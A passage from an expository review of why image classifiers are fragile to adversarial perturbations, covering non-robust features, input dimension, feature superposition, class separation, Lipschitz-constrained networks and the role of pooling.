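To a person, nearly all the new training labels look wrong. Yet the second network classified about 63% of the test images correctly, when guessing would give 10%. It couldn't have learned this from the visible objects, because the labels were chosen at random. The perturbations must have contained patterns that also identify the classes in unaltered images.

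Some perturbations might include faint traces of the target's shape, which could account for part of the 63%. In a stricter version, every image of a class received the label of the next class in the list. A network that learned from the visible objects would get every test image wrong, but the trained network was still about 44% accurate.

Ilyas and colleagues also ran the converse experiment, building training images that kept mainly the features an adversarially trained network uses. Ordinary training on these images produced a network with some robustness. Because the architecture and loss stayed the same and only the data changed, this result is strong evidence for explanation (d), that training produces the fragility.

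This account, in which fragile networks fail by using additional evidence, competes with the claim that they have lost the evidence they need. But it could include a weaker version of the pooling account, in which pooling makes fragile features easier to learn. Pooling may do this because averaging over a whole image adds up faint patterns spread across it, as it did with mean brightness in the dot images. The relabeling experiment doesn't test this because it doesn't vary the pooling.

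### Gradients and the number of pixels

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues, in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, traced the growth of fragility with image size to the way networks start out. Consider a unit connected to all d pixels. Its initial weights are usually of size about 1/√d, to keep its response at a reasonable level. An attacker who changes every pixel by ε in the worst direction then changes the response by about

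d × ε × 1/√d = ε√d.

The factor √d is about 55 for a CIFAR-10 image and about 388, seven times as large, for a 224 × 224-pixel color image.

The derivation conflicts with the view that pooling is necessary for fragility, because it also covers networks without pooling. But pixel count isn't sufficient for fragility either, since both networks in each *RobustBench* pair receive images of the same size.

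Pooling can even undo the effect. Suppose we enlarge an image by repeating each pixel four times. An attack that changes every pixel by at most ε changes the average of each group of four by at most ε. A network that first averages each group therefore has the same robust radius in the maximum norm as it had on the original image.

### Interference between features

A more recent explanation is superposition, in which a layer represents more features than it has dimensions, so that their directions overlap.

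Suppose a network has four inputs, each the evidence for one class, and must pass them through a two-dimensional layer. It can point class 1 right, class 2 up, class 3 left and class 4 down. The score for class 1 is then x₁ − x₃, and the score for class 2 is x₂ − x₄. For the input (1, 0.4, 0, 0), class 1 leads by 0.6. An attacker can make the two scores equal by changing each input by 0.15, which gives (0.85, 0.55, 0.15, −0.15). Input 1 is still the largest, and two of the four changes are to inputs that should not affect the choice between classes 1 and 2. The perturbation has length 0.30. If the layer had four dimensions, one for each class, the perturbation would need a length of 0.42.

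Stevinson and colleagues trained small linear networks on a task like this one. The directions that PGD found had a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97 with the best directions predicted from the overlap, where 1 is a perfect match and random directions average zero. When the layer had as many dimensions as there were classes, none of 1,000 attacks succeeded. Attacks also transferred between networks, and their success rate rose from 5% to 98% as the networks' arrangements of features became more alike.

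Stevinson and colleagues' tests on real images are less conclusive. They inserted a narrow layer before the classifier of a vision transformer and compared each attack's effect on the class scores with the pattern predicted from the overlap between classes. On CIFAR-10, the correlation was 0.89 with two dimensions but only 0.16 with ten, when the ten classes no longer needed to share dimensions. Attacks still succeeded with ten dimensions, so overlap between the class directions can't be the whole cause, though the features in earlier layers may overlap. They describe superposition as sufficient for fragility but not necessary.

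*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) reports that ordinary networks had about twice as much interference between features as robust ones. Adversarial training might increase robustness by reducing interference, or it might cause both changes separately.

This explanation could include the pooling account. The final pooling layer of a ResNet-50 reduces a 7 by 7 grid with 2,048 responses at each position to 2,048 numbers, which leaves far fewer dimensions for the features. But the linear networks were fragile without any pooling. Robust training also leaves an architecture's dimensions unchanged, so interference can explain the *RobustBench* pairs only if that training arranges the features differently or uses fewer of them.

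### How far apart the classes are

In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang and colleagues measured the distances between images in standard datasets. In CIFAR-10, the closest training images from different classes differ by about 0.21 in the maximum norm. Half that distance is more than three times the usual attack limit of 8/255, or about 0.031. Some classifier could therefore label all these images correctly and resist every attack of the usual size, so similarity between classes does not make fragility unavoidable here.

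A shift-invariant classifier has to separate orbits, the sets of shifted copies of each image, and these can be closer together than the images themselves. Shifts would rule out robustness at 8/255 only if they reduced the smallest distance between images of different classes by a factor of more than three.

The result shows that a robust classifier exists but not that a network can learn it. For example, copying the label of the nearest training image gives the right answer for well under half of the CIFAR-10 test images. The distance between sampled images can also overstate the distance between the classes as people see them. In Bartoldson and colleagues' test, the 10% of attacked images that no longer fit their labels lie within 8/255 of a test image, closer than any dataset image of another class.

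### Networks that cannot stretch distances

To prevent the stretching that Szegedy and colleagues described, some researchers build every layer with a Lipschitz constant of at most 1. The whole network then has a constant of at most 1. The gap g between an image's two highest scores has a Lipschitz constant of at most √2, because one score can fall while the other rises, so the image's robust radius is guaranteed to be at least g/√2.

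Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the network classifies correctly and for which its prediction is guaranteed not to change within a stated radius. Unlike a score under AutoAttack, it is a lower bound on robust accuracy. As Brau and colleagues point out, a network can be hard to fool even without a proof that it is, so low certified accuracy doesn't by itself mean the network is fragile.

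These networks have long been less accurate than ordinary ones. In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) report that most had 32 million weights or fewer and failed to fit even CIFAR-100 well. Their own network has up to 2 billion weights and raised certified accuracy on ImageNet by up to 8 percentage points for perturbations of Euclidean size 1.

The constraint removes explanation (b) by design. In the stripe example, a blur left two classes 0.02 apart, and an ordinary readout could restore the gap with a weight of 100. A network with a constant of 1 can't do this, so its guaranteed radius there is at most 0.01. For a larger radius, it must keep the classes further apart at every layer. It also can't score two animals very differently if their photographs differ by only a few faint pixels, even if those pixels reliably distinguish them.

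The designers want the layers to preserve distances, since a layer that shrinks them reduces the margin. But Hu and colleagues prove that a single-channel convolution with circular padding preserves all distances only if its filter has exactly one nonzero weight, equal to 1 or −1. Such a filter only shifts the image and, if the weight is −1, reverses its sign. An averaging filter erases fine stripes and an edge filter erases uniform areas, so neither preserves all distances.

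Several channels together can recover this selectivity. If two channels contain a and b, the network can replace them with (a + b)/√2 and (a − b)/√2. The first responds to what a and b share, the second responds to how they differ, and the pair has the same total length as before. LipNeXt shifts some channels by one position and then mixes the channels in this way, but it cannot keep an edge response and discard the rest in the same step.

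LipNeXt still pools over positions, but it uses the square root of the sum of squares instead of the mean. Pooling the positive and negative pixels of the dot images separately in this way gives 1 and 0 for a white dot in any position, and 0 and 1 for a black dot. A classifier that compares the two numbers has a robust radius of 0.707, the same as with maximum pooling.

### Fragile networks without pooling

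Pooling is not necessary for fragility, since the earliest evidence of fragility already included models without it. Brau and colleagues credit Battista Biggio and colleagues with showing, independently of Szegedy's group, that small malicious changes can fool support vector machines, which have no pooling layers. Szegedy and colleagues also found adversarial examples for fully connected networks trained on handwritten digits.

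The vision transformer DeiT-S has no convolutional pooling, but in Bai and colleagues' comparison on photographs its accuracy fell to zero at a perturbation size of 4/255, as ResNet-50's did. DeiT-S does divide the image into patches, which is a form of coarse sampling, but Daniely and Mehalel's theorem and Stevinson and colleagues' linear networks show that fragility doesn't require coarse sampling either.

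Pooling might still make networks more fragile. Besides their MNIST result, Singla and colleagues report that fully connected networks were more robust than ResNets on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, but those networks differ in far more than pooling. Bai and colleagues compared a more closely matched pair, DeiT-S and a ResNet-50 with the same smooth nonlinearity, and found them equally robust after adversarial training.
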